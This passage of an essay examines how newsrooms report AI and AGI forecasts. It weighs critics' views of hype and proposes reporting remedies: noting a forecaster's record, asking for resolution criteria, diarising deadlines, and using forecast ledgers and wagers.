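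In *The media reckons with AGI*, Shakeel Hashim compares today's newsrooms with those that treated climate change as an open debate for decades after the NASA scientist James Hansen warned the US Senate about it in 1988. He wants journalists to stop dismissing AGI as a marketing stunt and to examine what it would mean for inequality, policing and war. The cases give his argument some support, since someone who read only the plateau stories of August 2025 would have been badly prepared for 2026.

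The comparison with climate change is weaker on the evidence, because climate scientists came to agree on the cause and direction of warming, while AI researchers' estimates of when AGI will arrive differ by decades. Hashim concedes that people have wrongly thought AGI imminent before. He also reports that many people at AI companies expected it within two years, which runs to about the end of 2026. Hashim edits an AI newsletter and is grants director of Tarbell, which funds AI journalism, so he has a professional interest in more coverage.

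Read takes the opposite view. He told CJR that AGI has no accepted, measurable definition, and that journalists who say it is coming help AI companies raise money. OpenAI's contract at the time also allowed it to end its partnership with Microsoft once its board declared that it had achieved AGI. In *The AI backlash backlash*, Read adds that the term makes people wait anxiously for a single event, when AI is already changing things gradually. He thinks insiders have predicted AGI for so long that they have little credibility when they give dates. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* likewise treats talk of AGI as marketing, and cites Roose's column.

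Musk's record supports what Read says about dates, and the money governments spent to compete with Japan's Fifth Generation supports what he says about who benefits. But his proposal that journalists drop the term "AGI" would have made little difference to most of the cases, because Dostert, Rosenblatt, Hinton and Amodei all made their forecasts without it. Read also wrote in March 2025 that evidence of a slowdown in AI progress was growing. But by December, according to Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025), the best model METR had tested could complete programming tasks four times as long as OpenAI's o1 could.

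Rasmus Kleis Nielsen and Timnit Gebru object to uncritical repetition more than to the word. Nielsen quotes Gebru asking why news organisations don't check "what they wrote decades ago". The question suits the 1967 story, whose reporter could have found Georgetown's earlier promise in any newspaper library. But old coverage can also mislead. A reporter who checked the archives in August 2025 would have found more than one AI winter and might reasonably have expected another.

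In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, Karpf argues that AI is real but the hype is manufactured. His view fits the cases better than either of the other positions. The perceptron did learn to tell left from right, but a news agency described it as a machine that would be conscious of its existence.

### What hype does for a newsroom

Lewis and colleagues are less concerned with whether hype is accurate than with what it does inside journalism. They divide its effects by whether they are symbolic or material and by whether they occur inside the profession or outside it. This gives four functions, and a fifth that applies to all of them:

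- Attentional (symbolic, inside): a journalist gains standing with colleagues as an expert on the new technology, or as a prominent critic of it.
- Orientational (material, inside): managers use hype to decide where to put scarce money and staff. At the Associated Press, projects became easier to justify once people called them "AI projects".
- Signalling (symbolic, outside): newsrooms tell the public how much a technology matters, and advertise their own use of it to look modern.
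- Mobilising (material, outside): publishers sign deals with AI companies, and unions bargain for protection from automation.
- Reflexive (all of the above): journalists reconsider what their own work is for.

The essay is a commentary with no new data, but it suggests why a newsroom might repeat a forecast that few of its staff believe. It may also explain where follow-ups appear, since an article about unmet promises about AI improves the standing of a writer known for scepticism but does little for a newspaper that is promoting its own AI projects. Nobody has tested this, and Lohr's article in The New York Times is an obvious exception.

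### What a reporter can do

The easiest remedy is to include a sentence on the forecaster's record. China's National Business Daily told readers in two sentences that Musk had already missed a date for approval in China. But many forecasters have no record, as Dostert didn't in 1954, and a good record can mislead. In 2016 Hinton had an excellent record because he had been right about neural networks, and reporting it would have made his advice about radiologists more persuasive.

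Asking for a resolution criterion works better for a first forecast. If someone had asked Amodei "whose code?" in March 2025, people would have had much less to argue about in September. Forecasters may refuse to answer, as Brockman in effect did at the Astra briefing, but readers can learn from a refusal too.

A reporter can also put the deadline in a diary. An AI desk could enter these dates now:

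| Date | Forecast | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | OpenAI will have an internal AGI system | Whether any outsider has examined it |
| 31 December 2026 | Musk: fully autonomous Teslas in "dozens of major cities" | How many cities have them without supervisors |
| March 2027 to March 2028 | AGI, according to people in AI companies and government who spoke to the columnist Ezra Klein | What definition they had in mind |
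| 31 December 2027 | Musk: AI does "anything digital" at a superhuman level | Which digital jobs people still do better |
| 31 December 2027 | Marcus: no AGI in 2026 or 2027 | Whether Marcus accepts the same evidence as Musk |

The last entry comes from Marcus's *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*. Marcus doubted that many people would still publicly disagree with it. Huang publicly disagreed in September. Diaries work best for short deadlines, and a newspaper would need a shared calendar that stays in use when staff change.

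### One headline rewritten

On 15 May 2025 The New York Times published *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), a conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo about the *AI 2027* scenario. One of its headlines was "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". But AI takes over in only one of the scenario's two endings, and Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2028.

| | As published | With the remedies applied |
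|---|---|---|
| Headline | The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination | Superhuman A.I. Could Come in 2027, Forecaster Says, but Later Is Likelier |
| Subheading | Losing your job may be the best-case scenario | Daniel Kokotajlo puts even odds on 2028 |
| Record | | In 2021 Kokotajlo published a forecast of AI up to 2026. Here is how its first four years compare with events. |
| Criterion and date | | In the scenario, AI does all the programming at a leading company by early 2027. We will report in April 2027 whether that has happened. |
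| Note added later | | 10 November 2026: Kokotajlo's team now expects AI that outperforms the best human researchers in 2027. |

The new headline is duller and would probably get fewer clicks. The other additions would take a reporter perhaps an hour. The 2021 essay was public, and Kokotajlo later assessed it himself in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The note in the last row would put the article at step 4, which no newspaper in these cases is known to have reached.

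### Ledgers and wagers

Some websites now keep public records of forecasts. In early September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed 11 forecasts. Of the five that had been settled, only one had come true, a prediction that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

That figure is weak evidence about AI forecasts in general, because the site aims to log the "loudest" predictions, which are often bold and have early dates. Forecasts with later dates don't count towards the rate until someone settles them. The site listed three of the open forecasts as on track, and if all three came true before any others were settled, the rate would rise to four out of eight, or 50%. The 11 include no prediction that AI will stall, so the site can't record a failure by a sceptic like Cal Newport.

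Grading can also distort the result. The ledger quotes Hinton's forecast that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, but titles it "Radiologists obsolete" and grades it on whether demand for radiologists fell. It leaves out his alternative of ten years. Its evidence is a 17.3% rise in the number of radiologists from 2014 to 2023 and a projection that runs to 2055. Those figures are strong evidence against Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, but they don't measure whether deep learning reads scans better than radiologists do. Two AI models checked the verdict and agreed with it, but their agreement mainly confirms that the evidence fits the criterion the site chose.

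AGIRecord, a similar site whose address includes the words "boys who cried AI", lists Roose's column as a forecast that AGI would arrive in 2026. Its quotation joins his prediction that a company will claim to have built AGI, which has more or less happened, with a statement that he expects AGI itself in 2026. The site gives both a single entry, marked open, so if most people decide on 31 December that AGI hasn't arrived, the correct prediction will be recorded as part of a failed one.

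Forecasters who grade themselves know what they meant, but they also choose the questions. Marcus counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. It is easier to score well by predicting that things won't happen, since most major developments don't happen in any given year.

Two people who bet on a prediction have to agree in advance on a criterion for settling it. The ledger's one success came from a bet between two AI researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, and the Olympiad's published cutoff of 35 points out of 42 left little to dispute. But the most quoted forecasters can ignore wagers, as Musk did when Marcus and an investor offered to bet him $10 million. Reporters can still use a criterion when nobody takes the bet. Marcus and Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, have drawn up ten very different tasks and agreed that a system able to do at least eight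 would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Reporters can ask the next executive who announces AGI how many of the ten the new model has done.
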